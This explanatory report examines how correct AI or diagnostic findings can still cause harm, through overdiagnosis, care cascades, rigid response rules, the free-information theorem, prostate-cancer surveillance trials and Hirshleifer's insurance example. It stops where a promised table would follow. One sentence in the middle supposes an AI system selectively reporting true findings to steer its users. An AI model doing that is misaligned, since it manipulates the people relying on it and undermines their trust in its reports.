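# Harms that arise from acting on accurate AI outputs rather than from AI errors

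## How a correct finding can lead to harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be right and still leave people worse off. Suppose a program that reads medical scans correctly identifies a growth in a patient's kidney. Surgeons remove it and the patient dies of complications, although the growth would never have caused a symptom. A test of the program's accuracy would count this case as a success. The harm came from the response, which here means whatever a person or institution does after receiving an output.

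Any accurate finding, flag or prediction from an AI system can lead to harm. For example, a system may correctly flag a conversation that a company might pass to the police, or find a real security flaw in software, and people's reaction to either can do damage. Making the system more accurate, which is the usual remedy for bad outputs, may not prevent this harm, and a system that finds more true things also gives people more to act on. Doctors have argued about this problem for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from medicine.

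### The medical vocabulary

A *false positive* is a report that something is present when it is not. The Wassermann blood test for syphilis, introduced in 1906, produced many of them. *Overdiagnosis and overtreatment over time* (Martin, Podolsky and Greene, 2015) describes how medical journals filled with reports of people without syphilis who suffered the toxic effects of arsenic and mercury treatments. The army turned away healthy men, and some people free of disease could not marry.

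*Overdiagnosis* is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient, though to the patient it can feel the same as a false positive. In *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, Welch and Black (2010) explain that this can happen when a tumour never progresses, or when it progresses so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. In both cases, the tumour meets the pathologist's criteria for cancer.

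The first paper to use the word "overdiagnosis" appeared in 1924 and concerned tuberculosis diagnoses in people without the bacteria, which doctors today would call misdiagnosis, according to Gram, Kramer and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"*. The modern idea goes back to writing on cancer screening in the late 1960s, and a 2011 book by Welch and two co-authors made the term popular, as Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015) note in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*. In 2021 the US National Library of Medicine added an official definition to the list of subject headings it uses to index medical papers, but this has only partly cleared up the confusion. Gram and colleagues checked 227 papers under the new heading and found that about a quarter were not about overdiagnosis, and most of those were about misdiagnosis.

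Researchers also disagree about how to define overdiagnosis. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, describe one camp that counts only diagnoses of conditions that would never have caused symptoms, and another that also counts any diagnosis that turns out useless or does more harm than good. Carter and colleagues are closer to the second camp. In their narrow sense, an overdiagnosis is a diagnosis that brings the person no net benefit. But if the definition depends on benefit, a diagnosis could stop being an overdiagnosis because a hospital adopted a gentler treatment, even though nothing changed in the patient's body or the test. Defining overdiagnosis by the harmlessness of the condition is better for tracing where a harm came from, because it separates the finding from the response to it.

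*Overtreatment* is treatment that cannot benefit the person who receives it. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, separates two kinds. In one, doctors treat an overdiagnosed condition, so the patient can only lose. In the other, the condition may matter, but the best evidence shows that the treatment does not work. Overtreatment can therefore happen without overdiagnosis. The reverse is also possible, though Brodersen thinks it is rare.

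An *incidental finding* is something a doctor finds while looking for something else. Doctors call a growth found this way an *incidentaloma*, a half-joking word that Geelhoed and Druy coined in 1982, according to the case report *A Rare Presentation of Adrenocortical Carcinoma*. By then, better scanners had begun to show unexpected lumps on the adrenal glands of people with no symptoms. *Incidentalomas* (Chojniak, 2015) retells the experience of William Casarella, a radiologist who had a routine scan of his own bowel. The scan found nothing wrong there but showed other things, which led to a needle biopsy, then chest surgery, several days in hospital and some weeks of recovery.

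Casarella went through a *cascade*, a chain of tests, treatments or official actions in which each step prompts the next. Mold and Stein (1986) introduced the term to medicine in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients*. Ganguli (2022), in *Curbing Cascades of Care*, illustrates it with Rodrigo, a healthy man of 30 who goes for an annual check-up. His doctor hears a heart murmur, probably a harmless one, and orders an ultrasound of the heart. The ultrasound suggests high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A cardiologist sees Rodrigo and sends him to hospital, where doctors thread a catheter into his heart and find normal pressures. Each step seemed reasonable given the one before. The cascade began with a real murmur and continued because of a misleading ultrasound result. Cascades often involve both true and false findings, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of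 them caused the harm.

Some cascades save lives. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019), 376 US internists described what had followed incidental findings in their own practice. About 91% had seen a cascade lead to an important and treatable finding, such as a cancer, and 94% had seen one that led to no such finding. Fruitless cascades were more common, with 31% of the doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for useful ones. The doctors reported harm to patients or themselves in most of their recent cascades, including most of the useful ones. These results rest on the doctors' recollections, and the researchers counted a doctor's own frustration as a harm.

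*Iatrogenic harm* is harm caused by medical care. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (Morris, McCloskey and Bulman, 2022) traces the term to Bleuler's 1924 psychiatry textbook, where it described patients who reacted badly to hearing a doctor's diagnosis. That meaning is closer to the subject of this report than the modern one, which also covers infections and surgical mistakes. *The Moment of Patient Safety* (Sirrs, 2024) quotes the American physician Robert Moser, who by 1956 was writing of "diseases of medical progress", to show how doctors tolerated such injuries for the sake of better treatment. Earlier generations had blamed the injuries on individual clinicians or bad luck, but around 2000 British health officials began to attribute them to the whole system of care. Morris and colleagues describe how social workers also used the idea of iatrogenic harm to question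 the adage that doing something is better than doing nothing.

### Was the output right, and did the response help?

Cases differ in whether the output was accurate and in whether the response to it left people better off than if nobody had received the output. All four combinations are possible.

| | The response helped | The response harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The output was right | Surgeons remove a growth that would have killed the patient | Surgeons remove a harmless growth and the patient dies |
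| The output was wrong | A false alarm leads to a second scan, which happens to catch a real disease | A person without syphilis takes arsenic for it |

The diabetes drug Orinase is a large example from medical history of how a correct finding can lead to harm. When Upjohn began selling it in 1957, it was the first diabetes drug that patients could swallow. Until then, doctors had mostly treated people who had symptoms, or at least sugar in their urine. According to Martin and colleagues, by the mid-1960s doctors had diagnosed millions of people with "chemical diabetes" because of a high blood sugar reading alone, and had put them on the drug indefinitely. The readings could be correct. But when the US National Institutes of Health funded a large trial to find out whether the drug helped people without symptoms, the researchers stopped it early because patients on Orinase were dying of heart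 and circulatory disease more often than patients on a placebo.

It took a trial to show this because the second question is very hard to answer for one person. Welch and Black point out that doctors can identify a patient as overdiagnosed only if the patient is never treated and later dies of something else. If a patient has the operation and does well, the operation may have saved them or made no difference. Researchers therefore have to compare groups. Carter (2017) argues in *Overdiagnosis* that a rise in diagnoses is not enough to show overdiagnosis, and that researchers also need data on the benefits and harms of those diagnoses.

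When an AI error causes harm, correcting the output prevents the harm. For example, a person without syphilis who gets a true negative instead of a false positive won't be treated with arsenic. But correcting the output cannot help a patient with a harmless kidney growth, because the output was already correct.

In these cases, the people who act on a correct finding are mostly trying to help, though self-interest can play a part. Upjohn profited from every new diagnosis and funded research into early treatment, but public health officials saw early treatment as a way to prevent blindness, amputations and deaths. Deliberate misuse is different because somebody wants the harm. A stalker who uses an AI system to find a victim's address relies on a true output, and the sensible remedies are to refuse the request or stop the stalker.

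The last related problem is an AI system that pursues its own aims, for instance by choosing which true things to report in order to steer its users. That would be serious, but accurate findings can do harm even when the system producing them has no aims. X-rays and blood tests, for example, have led to overdiagnosis for decades.

### What an output states and what its reader takes from it

Much of the harm begins when people take a correct output to mean more than it does.

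A correct diagnosis of cancer can mislead a patient because the meaning of the word has changed. Welch and Black quote a medical dictionary that defined cancer as a disease "the natural course of which is fatal". That was roughly true when doctors diagnosed it only in people who already had symptoms. Screening and sensitive scanners now find tumours in people without symptoms, and the word covers abnormal cells that may grow fast, grow slowly, stop growing or shrink. A pathologist who writes "cancer" is describing cells at one moment, but the patient takes the word as a prediction of how the disease will progress.

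Far more people have thyroid cancer than are seriously harmed by it. In one study that Welch and Black cite, investigators examined thin slices of the thyroid glands of 101 dead people in Finland and found at least one small cancer in 36% of the people. They estimated that with thin enough slices they would have found one in nearly everybody. The lifetime risk of dying from thyroid cancer, or of having it spread through the body, is about 0.1%. If an AI system correctly reported every one of these small cancers, almost every patient who took the report as a warning of death would be mistaken.

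Whether a tumour will ever harm a patient depends on its size when doctors find it, how fast it grows, and what else is likely to kill the patient first. Even a fast-growing cancer can be overdiagnosed in someone with little time left to live. The same report on a tumour's cells could therefore save a 50-year-old but only harm a 90-year-old.

The same gap exists outside medicine. Suppose an AI system flags a message in which someone has typed a threat to kill a colleague. The flag is accurate if the words are there, but whoever receives the flag wants to know whether the writer means them. The writer may be drafting a crime novel, quoting a song or venting after a bad day. Similarly, a software flaw may be real but be in a part of the program that no attacker can reach.

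A correct finding can lead to harm even when nobody misreads it. Doctors may know that most of the growths they find are harmless and still treat all of them, because they cannot tell which ones are not. Welch and Black say that doctors tend to do this. A hospital may also have a response rule, a standing practice that links an output to an action, such as "biopsy every nodule above a set size", and staff can follow it without forming any view about the danger. When people do misread a finding, one could object that the harm is an ordinary error after all, because if everyone who reads "cancer" or "threat" takes it to mean danger, then perhaps that is what the output means in effect. This objection has some force against a system whose designers know how people will read its reports and do nothing about it.

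### One detector, two results

The harm from a correct finding can depend heavily on how people respond to it. In an invented example, a detector screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a growth. It finds all 200 and raises no false alarms, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it clears) are both perfect. Left untreated, two of the growths would kill and the other 198 would never cause trouble, but nobody can tell at the start which are which.

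The treatment kills 1% of the people who receive it and injures another 10%, and it saves only one of the two people with a deadly growth. Suppose first that doctors treat all 200 people with a growth. They save one life, but the treatment kills two people and injures twenty.

Now suppose the doctors watch the growths and treat only the ones that get bigger. Ten do, including the two deadly ones. The doctors still save one life. Treating ten patients causes an expected 0.1 deaths and one injury.

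| | No screening | Treat all 200 | Watch, then treat 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from growths | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected deaths from treatment | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total expected deaths | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Expected injuries from treatment | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The two hospitals have the same detector and the same patients, but screening causes one additional death overall in one hospital, while in the other it saves 0.9 of a life and causes one injury. In a study of accuracy, the detector would score perfectly in both. Real evaluations often have the same limitation. In *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) observe that researchers usually check whether a test can distinguish disease from no disease, but seldom whether it identifies the stages of disease that matter to the patient.

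Treatment saves one life however many harmless growths the doctors also treat, but each patient they treat has a 1% risk of dying from the treatment. If they treat *n* people, including the two with deadly growths, the expected net number of lives saved is 1 − 0.01*n*. That is zero at 100 patients, so the screening saves lives on balance below that number and causes a net loss of life above it.

The same calculation applies to a single patient, whose newly found growth has a 1 in 100 chance of being deadly. Immediate treatment lowers that risk by half a percentage point but adds a full percentage point of risk from the treatment itself. A patient who knew these odds and cared only about survival would refuse. The true finding therefore leads to harm in the first hospital only if someone misreads it out of fear, a rule ignores the odds, or nobody has worked out the odds.

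The example favours watching in two ways. It assumes that waiting for a growth to get bigger does not harm the one patient whom treatment can save. If waiting cut that patient's chance of being saved to below one in ten, watching would do slightly worse than no screening at all, though still much better than treating everybody. The example also assumes that the other 190 people are content to live with a growth they know they have. Piessens and colleagues report that watching brings anxiety and repeated tests, and often ends in treatment anyway. By the calculation above, watching still saves lives as long as fewer than 90 of those 190 people are eventually treated.

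## The view that accurate findings help and bad responses should be fixed

In the example of the two hospitals, only the doctors' response differed, so one natural reaction is that the detector was not the problem. On this view, people should keep making accurate findings and fix whatever goes wrong afterwards.

The best argument for this view is a theorem from decision theory that free information never lowers a rational decision maker's expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities.

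### The free-information theorem

The theorem answers an old puzzle about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells the philosopher A. J. Ayer's version, about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can calculate the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and everything else they know about the race. Both calculations may be correct, yet anyone would rather bet on the second. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well as a less-informed one. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each found similar results earlier.

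The proof is short. Suppose a doctor must choose between several actions, and can first see a test result that costs nothing.

1. Without the result, the doctor picks the action with the highest expected utility. Call it A.
2. With the result, the doctor could still do A whatever the result shows. This plan has the same expected utility as not looking.
3. Once the result is in, another action may have a higher expected utility than A. If so, the doctor switches and gains. If not, the doctor does A and loses nothing.
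4. The doctor therefore does at least as well as A after every possible result, and so does at least as well on average.

In symbols, where *a* is an action, *s* is a signal (any piece of information, such as a test result) and *EU* is expected utility:

Σₛ *P*(*s*) · maxₐ *EU*(*a* | *s*) ≥ maxₐ *EU*(*a*)

The left side is the best the doctor can do after each signal, averaged over all the signals. The right side is the best the doctor can do without a signal. The two sides are equal if one action is best after every signal. Otherwise, the information has a positive value. The proof depends on step 2. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) give the same reason for the result: a decision maker can ignore any information that does not help.

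The theorem is about averages. A patient may die from an operation prompted by an accurate test result, and the test may still have been worth having if it improved the odds for patients like this one.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one source of information as more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a person can use the first to match any expected losses achievable with the second. Blackwell proved that this is true whenever someone could reproduce the second source's results by adding noise to the first source's results or discarding part of them. Comparing free information with no information is the special case in which the second source reveals nothing.

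A more sensitive AI system is not always more informative in this sense. Suppose an old program flags only growths wider than a centimetre, and a new one flags growths of every size without reporting the size. A doctor cannot tell from the new flags which growths the old program would have flagged. If only the large growths are dangerous, even a perfectly rational doctor may do better with the old program. But if the new program also reports sizes, the doctor can work out which growths the old program would have flagged, and can no longer expect to do worse by switching.

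### A growth with a 5% chance of being dangerous

Suppose a patient has a growth with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Treatment lowers the patient's utility by 2 units if the growth is harmless and by 3 if it is dangerous. Leaving it alone doesn't change the patient's utility if it is harmless and lowers it by 10 if it is dangerous.

| | Harmless (95%) | Dangerous (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
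| Nobody finds the growth | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Doctors find it and always treat it | −2 | −3 | −2.05 |
| Doctors find it and leave it | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Doctors find it, and a further test tells dangerous from harmless | 0 | −3 | −0.15 |

If doctors always treat, the finding makes the patient worse off by 1.55. Either switching off the detector or leaving the growth alone would undo that loss. The further test would add another 0.35, but only if the growth has been found. This extra gain is the main reason to fix the response rather than give up the finding.

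If *p* is the chance that the growth is dangerous, the average harm is 2 + *p* with treatment and 10*p* without it. Treatment is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%.

The further test can help even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous growths and clears 90% of harmless ones. A positive result then raises the chance that the growth is dangerous to about 30%, so the doctor should treat it, and the expected utility of using the test is −0.41. If the test catches only 70% and clears 80%, a positive result raises the chance to only about 16%, and the doctor should ignore the result. Treating every patient who tests positive on this weaker test would give an expected utility of about −0.64, which is worse than if nobody had found the growth.

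### The theorem's conditions and the repairs they suggest

The theorem assumes a single decision maker who acts for the people affected, can ignore the signal, has sound beliefs and loses nothing by knowing. If an accurate finding does harm on average, at least one of these conditions has failed, and the failed condition suggests what to fix.

When several people react to the same finding, each can choose sensibly and all can still end up worse off. In the Hirshleifer effect, for example, public news of a risk destroys people's chance to insure against it. But *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, describes a class of games in which more information benefits every player. The fix for the harmful cases is to give the people involved a common goal or to put one of them in charge of the response.

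A decision maker may also have different interests from the person who bears the consequences. In the example, a surgeon who feared missing a dangerous growth just over four times as much as the patient did would want to operate at 5%. The surgeon might worry about a lawsuit or earn a fee for each operation. Hospitals and lawmakers could change fees and liability rules, or the surgeon could leave the choice to the patient.

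Step 2 of the proof fails if the decision maker has to act. A hospital rule may require a biopsy, or a company's policy may require staff to report every flagged threat to the police. The obvious fix is to change the rule to allow doing nothing. This is harder in software security, where the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has argued that nobody can ignore a real flaw.

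Unsound beliefs can make a bad response look like a good one. A patient who hears "cancer" and mistakes a 5% risk for a 50% risk will think treatment is worthwhile. Doctors could fix this by giving the probability along with the diagnosis. Until they do, refusing to learn the diagnosis may be reasonable. *Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth) shows that people who are unsure whether they will revise their beliefs correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem that free information is never worth refusing also fails for people with imprecise beliefs, such as that the risk is somewhere between 1% and 30%. Better research on how growths develop would narrow that range.

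Knowing something can also be harmful in itself. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reader who can find out who the villain is in a crime novel before choosing between it and a biography. The information is true and free, but it spoils the novel. According to Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the usual defence of the theorem is that such cases involve a hidden downside to learning. The theorem then still holds, but that doesn't help a patient who lies awake worrying about a harmless growth. In the example above, finding the growth and testing it further is worthwhile only if the harm to the patient from worrying is less than 0.35. Doctors can try to reduce that harm with reassurance or a less frightening name for the condition.

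The theorem cannot show whether people will make any of these repairs. Prostate cancer is a good case to examine because doctors tried to change the response to findings on a large scale.

### Active surveillance of prostate cancer

Screening for prostate cancer usually begins with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made in the prostate. Most of the cancers found this way grow slowly. Cooperberg, Meeks and colleagues (2023), in *Time Trends and Variation in the Use of Active Surveillance*, cite autopsy studies in which about half of men had the lowest grade of prostate cancer by their 70s or 80s. Doctors used to treat prostate cancers regardless of risk. Under *active surveillance*, they leave a low-risk cancer untreated, repeat the tests, and offer curative treatment if the cancer becomes more threatening.

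ProtecT, a British trial, compared this kind of response with immediate treatment. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a PSA test (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023). Doctors diagnosed 2,664 of them with cancer that had not spread beyond the prostate, and 1,643 of these men agreed to be randomly assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months for the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A 50% rise in PSA within a year, or any concern from the patient or doctor, led to a review. The researchers followed the men for a median of 15 years.

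| | Monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553 men) | Radiotherapy (545 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy by the end | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

About 97% of the men in each group avoided death from prostate cancer, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. With so few deaths, though, the trial could not show that the three responses were equally safe. Its results are compatible with surgery leading to anything from about two-thirds fewer prostate cancer deaths than monitoring to about 40% more. Monitoring was clearly worse at preventing the cancer from spreading, which happened in about twice as many men as in either of the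 other groups.

But the men who had immediate treatment suffered more side effects. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*, an economic analysis of ProtecT, reports that over the first six years, surgery harmed sexual function and bladder control more than monitoring did, and radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more than monitoring did. Cancerworld, a cancer magazine, reported that the urinary and sexual problems may last for up to 12 years.

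About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without any sign that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues attributed this to anxiety in the patients or their doctors. Some anxiety was understandable. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that staff had told the men that the cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure. Even so, the economic analysis found no evidence that anxiety or depression differed between the three groups. At the end of the trial, 24% of the men in the monitoring group were alive and had never been treated for the cancer.

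The trial compares responses to a diagnosis that every man already had, so it cannot show whether having the PSA test left the men better off. It also tested an older, less intensive form of monitoring, without the magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and routine repeat biopsies used in modern surveillance. Up to a third of the men turned out to have had more than low-risk cancer.

Later studies followed men under modern surveillance, with mostly good results. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an American group of 2,155 carefully monitored men. Their estimated risk of dying from prostate cancer within ten years was 0.1%, although about half had treatment in that time. Results in ordinary practice may be worse. Among 21,282 men in Ontario with low-grade cancer, survival from the cancer was about one percentage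 point lower under surveillance than with immediate treatment. The Ontario study used administrative records, so other differences between the two groups could explain some or all of that gap.

### How far doctors and patients adopted surveillance

Surveillance is now the preferred first response to low-risk prostate cancer for men healthy enough to benefit from a later cure, but it spread slowly. According to Cooperberg and colleagues, fewer than 10% of low-risk patients in ordinary American practices were under surveillance before 2010. In the practices they studied, the share rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in the first half of 2021. In a smaller Japanese study, *Prostate cancer detection in routine clinical practice*, the share rose from 2.3% in 2012 to 68% in 2022.

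A patient's chance of avoiding immediate treatment still depended heavily on the doctor. The share of low-risk patients under surveillance ranged from 4% to 78% across American practices, and from 0% to 100% across individual practitioners. These doctors had much the same tests and evidence, so the variation fits the view that the problem lies in how doctors respond to the results. It also shows that a poor response can persist long after a better one is available. A statewide programme in Michigan made surveillance a measure of good care and raised its use to about 75%, after which progress stalled.

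If the better response to a cancer is to leave it alone, somebody still has to keep checking it. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues cite a study of older American men who had no immediate treatment, in which insurance claims showed only 39% starting surveillance tests in the first year. Some of the others may have been too old or ill to benefit from a cure, or may have had tests that the claims missed. More recently, *A Payment Incentive to Improve Confirmatory Testing in Men With Prostate Cancer* reported on 6,609 low-risk patients, 73% of them under surveillance. The share of patients who had a follow-up test to confirm their low risk within six months of diagnosis rose from 45% in 2017 to 64% in 2022.

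The better response also helped change official advice about the test. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended against routine PSA tests. In 2018 it softened this advice, leaving each patient to decide with a doctor, and cited the growing use of surveillance as one reason.

But doctors also reduced overtreatment by finding fewer harmless cancers. Low-risk cases made up nearly half of new prostate cancer diagnoses in the 2000s, but less than a fifth in the practices that Cooperberg and colleagues studied. Doctors increasingly use scans and other tests to decide which men with a high PSA level need a biopsy, and these tests group the lowest-grade cancers with no cancer. Cooperberg and colleagues interpret this as an unspoken judgement that doctors do not need to find such cancers.

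## The view that some true findings should not be sought or shared

American doctors reduced the overtreatment of prostate cancer partly by looking less hard for the harmless kind. Some medical researchers think doctors should do this much more often. They agree that better responses to a diagnosis would help, but doubt that people who know about a cancer will leave it alone, so they would rather not find some cancers.

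The best known of these researchers is H. Gilbert Welch, who wrote the 2010 review of cancer overdiagnosis with William Black. *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (KevinMD, 2026), an essay that attacks Welch's position, quotes his warning about "finding a cancer that did not need to be found". Welch and Black do not oppose screening in general. They see little sign of overdiagnosis in cervical or bowel cancer, because many people have been screened for these cancers and the number of diagnoses has fallen. John Brodersen, a professor of general practice in Denmark, has also made overdiagnosis a central concern. *Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* (Brodersen, Kramer and colleagues, 2018) treats it as one cause of a wider excess of medical care.

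### The reservoir of harmless disease

According to Welch and Black, overdiagnosis requires both a reservoir of detectable but symptomless cancer and some activity that detects it. Autopsies of people who died of other causes indicate the reservoir's size. One team examined the prostates of 525 American men killed in accidents, and another examined those of 212 Greek men who died of causes other than prostate cancer. From such studies, Welch and Black estimate that 30% to 70% of men over 60 have a detectable prostate cancer. A man's lifetime risk of dying from prostate cancer, or of having it spread through the body, is about 4%.

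Suppose a test found every one of these cancers, and only four men in 100 were ever going to suffer serious harm from one. If 30 men in 100 had a cancer, 26 of the 30 cancers, or 87%, would be overdiagnosed. If 70 did, the share would be 94%. Both figures are probably too low, since some of the dangerous cancers would start only after the test.

How much undetected disease people find also depends on how hard they look. Autopsy studies have found undetected breast cancer in 7% to 39% of middle-aged women. Pathologists differ over which small abnormalities to call cancer, and some investigators cut fewer than ten slices per breast while others cut more than 200. A more sensitive scanner finds more disease in living patients, much as extra slices do at autopsy.

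An invented example shows why this can turn a useful test into a harmful one. An old scanner finds 100 growths, 30 of them dangerous. A new one finds the same growths and 300 smaller ones, six of them dangerous, so the chance that a detected growth is dangerous falls from 30% to 9%. In the earlier example of a growth that doctors could treat or leave, treatment was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 22%. If treatment has the same benefits and harms here, doctors who treat every growth they find produce a total gain of 70 units of utility with the old scanner and a loss of 476 with the new one, even though the new one finds more of the dangerous growths.

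Welch and Black report that when investigators screening for lung cancer in Japan switched from chest X-rays to more sensitive computed tomography (CT) scans, they found almost ten times as much lung cancer in the same population. By the end of the three-year programme, they had found it in about 11.5 of every 1,000 smokers and 10.5 of every 1,000 people who had never smoked. Smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of lung cancer, so if most of the detected cancers had been deadly, the difference between the groups should have been much bigger.

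Screening also tends to find slow tumours because they spend longer in the body before causing symptoms, an effect called length bias. If a fast tumour is detectable for six months before the patient feels ill and a slow one for ten years, a single scan on a random date is 20 times as likely to find the slow one.

*Overestimating Overdiagnosis in Breast Cancer Screening* uses length bias to argue against Welch. In the seven autopsy studies that Welch and Black relied on for breast cancer, investigators found hidden invasive cancer in at most 1.8% of women, with a median of 1.3%. That is close to the rate expected among living women who have not had screening, about 1%, which makes a large reservoir of invasive tumours that never grow unlikely. Most of the reservoir of hidden breast cancer must then be cancer *in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. On this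 account, the extra invasive cancers found by screening are mostly growing very slowly. This is a good objection to the idea that many invasive breast cancers stop growing. But by Welch and Black's definition, a slow tumour is still overdiagnosed if the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms. The objection also does not affect the prostate and thyroid figures.

AI could lead doctors to detect more of the reservoir in two ways. It can make faint abnormalities easier to see, and *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* lists AI among the imaging technologies that have probably increased detection of very early skin cancers. It can also make each scan cheaper to read, which may encourage doctors to order more scans, as Cancerworld's *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* points out.

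### Why nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed

Doctors cannot tell harmless cancers from dangerous ones at diagnosis, so they do not know which ones they could leave untreated. A pathologist's report describes the cancer at only one moment, and treatment then prevents anyone from seeing how it would have developed. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, calls this inability to identify the overdiagnosed patient "the core of the problem".

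Researchers can still count overdiagnosed cancers in a group. In a lung screening trial at the Mayo Clinic, doctors offered one group regular chest X-rays and tests of coughed-up mucus. After six years, they had found 143 lung cancers in that group and 87 in the control group. Some difference was expected because screening finds cancers earlier. If all the extra cancers were going to cause symptoms, the control group should eventually have caught up. But only ten catch-up cancers appeared over the next five years and none in the 16 years after that, which left an excess of 46. Screening had detected 90 of the cancers in the first group, so about half of those were overdiagnosed, though nobody could tell which ones.

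An AI system trained on pathologists' diagnoses has the same difficulty, because those diagnoses record what the cells looked like, not whether they later did harm. Adamson and Welch suggest training AI to recognise an intermediate category between cancer and no cancer. They argue that a patient has more reason for optimism when pathologists disagree about whether an early growth is cancer than when they all agree that it is. A system that reported this uncertainty would give doctors a reason to wait. But to learn which growths are harmless, it would need data on untreated patients, and there are few of those while doctors treat nearly everybody.

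### Why a finding is hard to ignore

*Solving the Overdiagnosis Dilemma* (2010), an editorial published alongside Welch and Black's review, says that harmless growths become a problem only because "we feel compelled to diagnose and treat them". Someone who wants to change how doctors respond to such growths could say the same. The two sides disagree about how easily doctors can resist the compulsion.

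Doctors who leave a growth alone risk blame if it turns out to be deadly. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* observes that people mostly think of diagnostic error as missing a disease, and patients worry about a missed diagnosis but know less about overdiagnosis. This encourages defensive medicine, in which doctors act to protect themselves from complaints or lawsuits. *Do doctors who order more routine medical tests diagnose more cancers?* lists defensive medicine as one reason doctors order routine tests.

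The law can also encourage doctors to treat. Doctors generally owe their patients reasonable care, and if a known growth later kills someone, a court may ask why nobody acted. A patient harmed by unnecessary surgery has a much weaker case, because it is hard to prove that the surgery was unnecessary. Hospitals and surgeons who charge for each procedure also earn more by operating than by waiting. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a review of thyroid cancer, lists financial incentives and a medical culture that favours more tests and treatment among the causes of overdiagnosis.

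Doctors also get misleading feedback. Patients come back ill when doctors miss a deadly cancer, but those treated for a harmless one usually survive and may thank them. Welch and Black call the result a popularity paradox, in which more overdiagnosis leads more people to believe that screening saved their lives, which makes screening more popular.

Survival statistics have the same flaw. Suppose 100 people are diagnosed with a cancer after developing symptoms, and 60 of them die within five years. The five-year survival rate is 40%. Screening then finds harmless cancers in another 100 people. If the same 60 people die, the survival rate rises to 70%, although screening has saved nobody.

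These pressures matter because finding a growth is worthwhile only if most patients get the better response. In the earlier example of a growth with a 5% chance of being dangerous, expected utility was −0.5 if nobody found it, −0.15 if doctors found it and gave a perfect further test, and −2.05 if they found it and always treated it. If doctors give some patients the further test and treat the rest without it, finding the growth is better than missing it only when more than about 82% get the test. With these invented numbers, patients could be worse off on average even if most doctors adopted the better response.

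These pressures are also why Welch and Black would change what counts as a finding. They suggest ignoring small abnormalities, or calling a test abnormal only if a growth gets bigger between two scans. Doctors already use size limits for some growths in the lungs and adrenal glands. But thresholds usually get lowered. For example, some doctors have argued for a prostate biopsy at a PSA level of 2.5 instead of 4, because men below the old limit can also have cancer. With a large enough reservoir of undetected cancer, that argument would justify lowering almost any threshold.

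### How an accurate forecast can destroy insurance

The harms described so far depend on somebody responding badly to a finding. But the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that true information can leave everyone worse off even if they all respond sensibly.

Suppose exactly one of two farmers will have a failed crop, and each is equally likely to be the one. A good crop brings in 100 and a failed crop brings in nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of income, so the first few units of income matter much more than the last few.

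The total harvest is 100 with or without a forecast. If the farmers agree in advance to share it, each gets 50 for certain, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If an accurate public forecast arrives before they can agree, the farmer with the good crop no longer has any reason to share. Before the forecast arrives, each farmer therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, and an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5.

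A guaranteed income of 25 also gives a utility of 5, so each farmer would pay up to 25 of the shared income of 50 to stop the forecast. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, reached the same general conclusion that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

The free-information theorem does not apply here because it assumes a single decision maker, who can always ignore new information. Sharing the crops requires both farmers to agree. The farmer whose crop is forecast to fail may be willing to ignore the forecast, but the other farmer isn't, so they can no longer share, which was their best option.

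Even so, each farmer has a reason to get the forecast privately, because a farmer who has it can share only when the news is bad, as long as the neighbour suspects nothing. The table gives a farmer's expected utility in each case.

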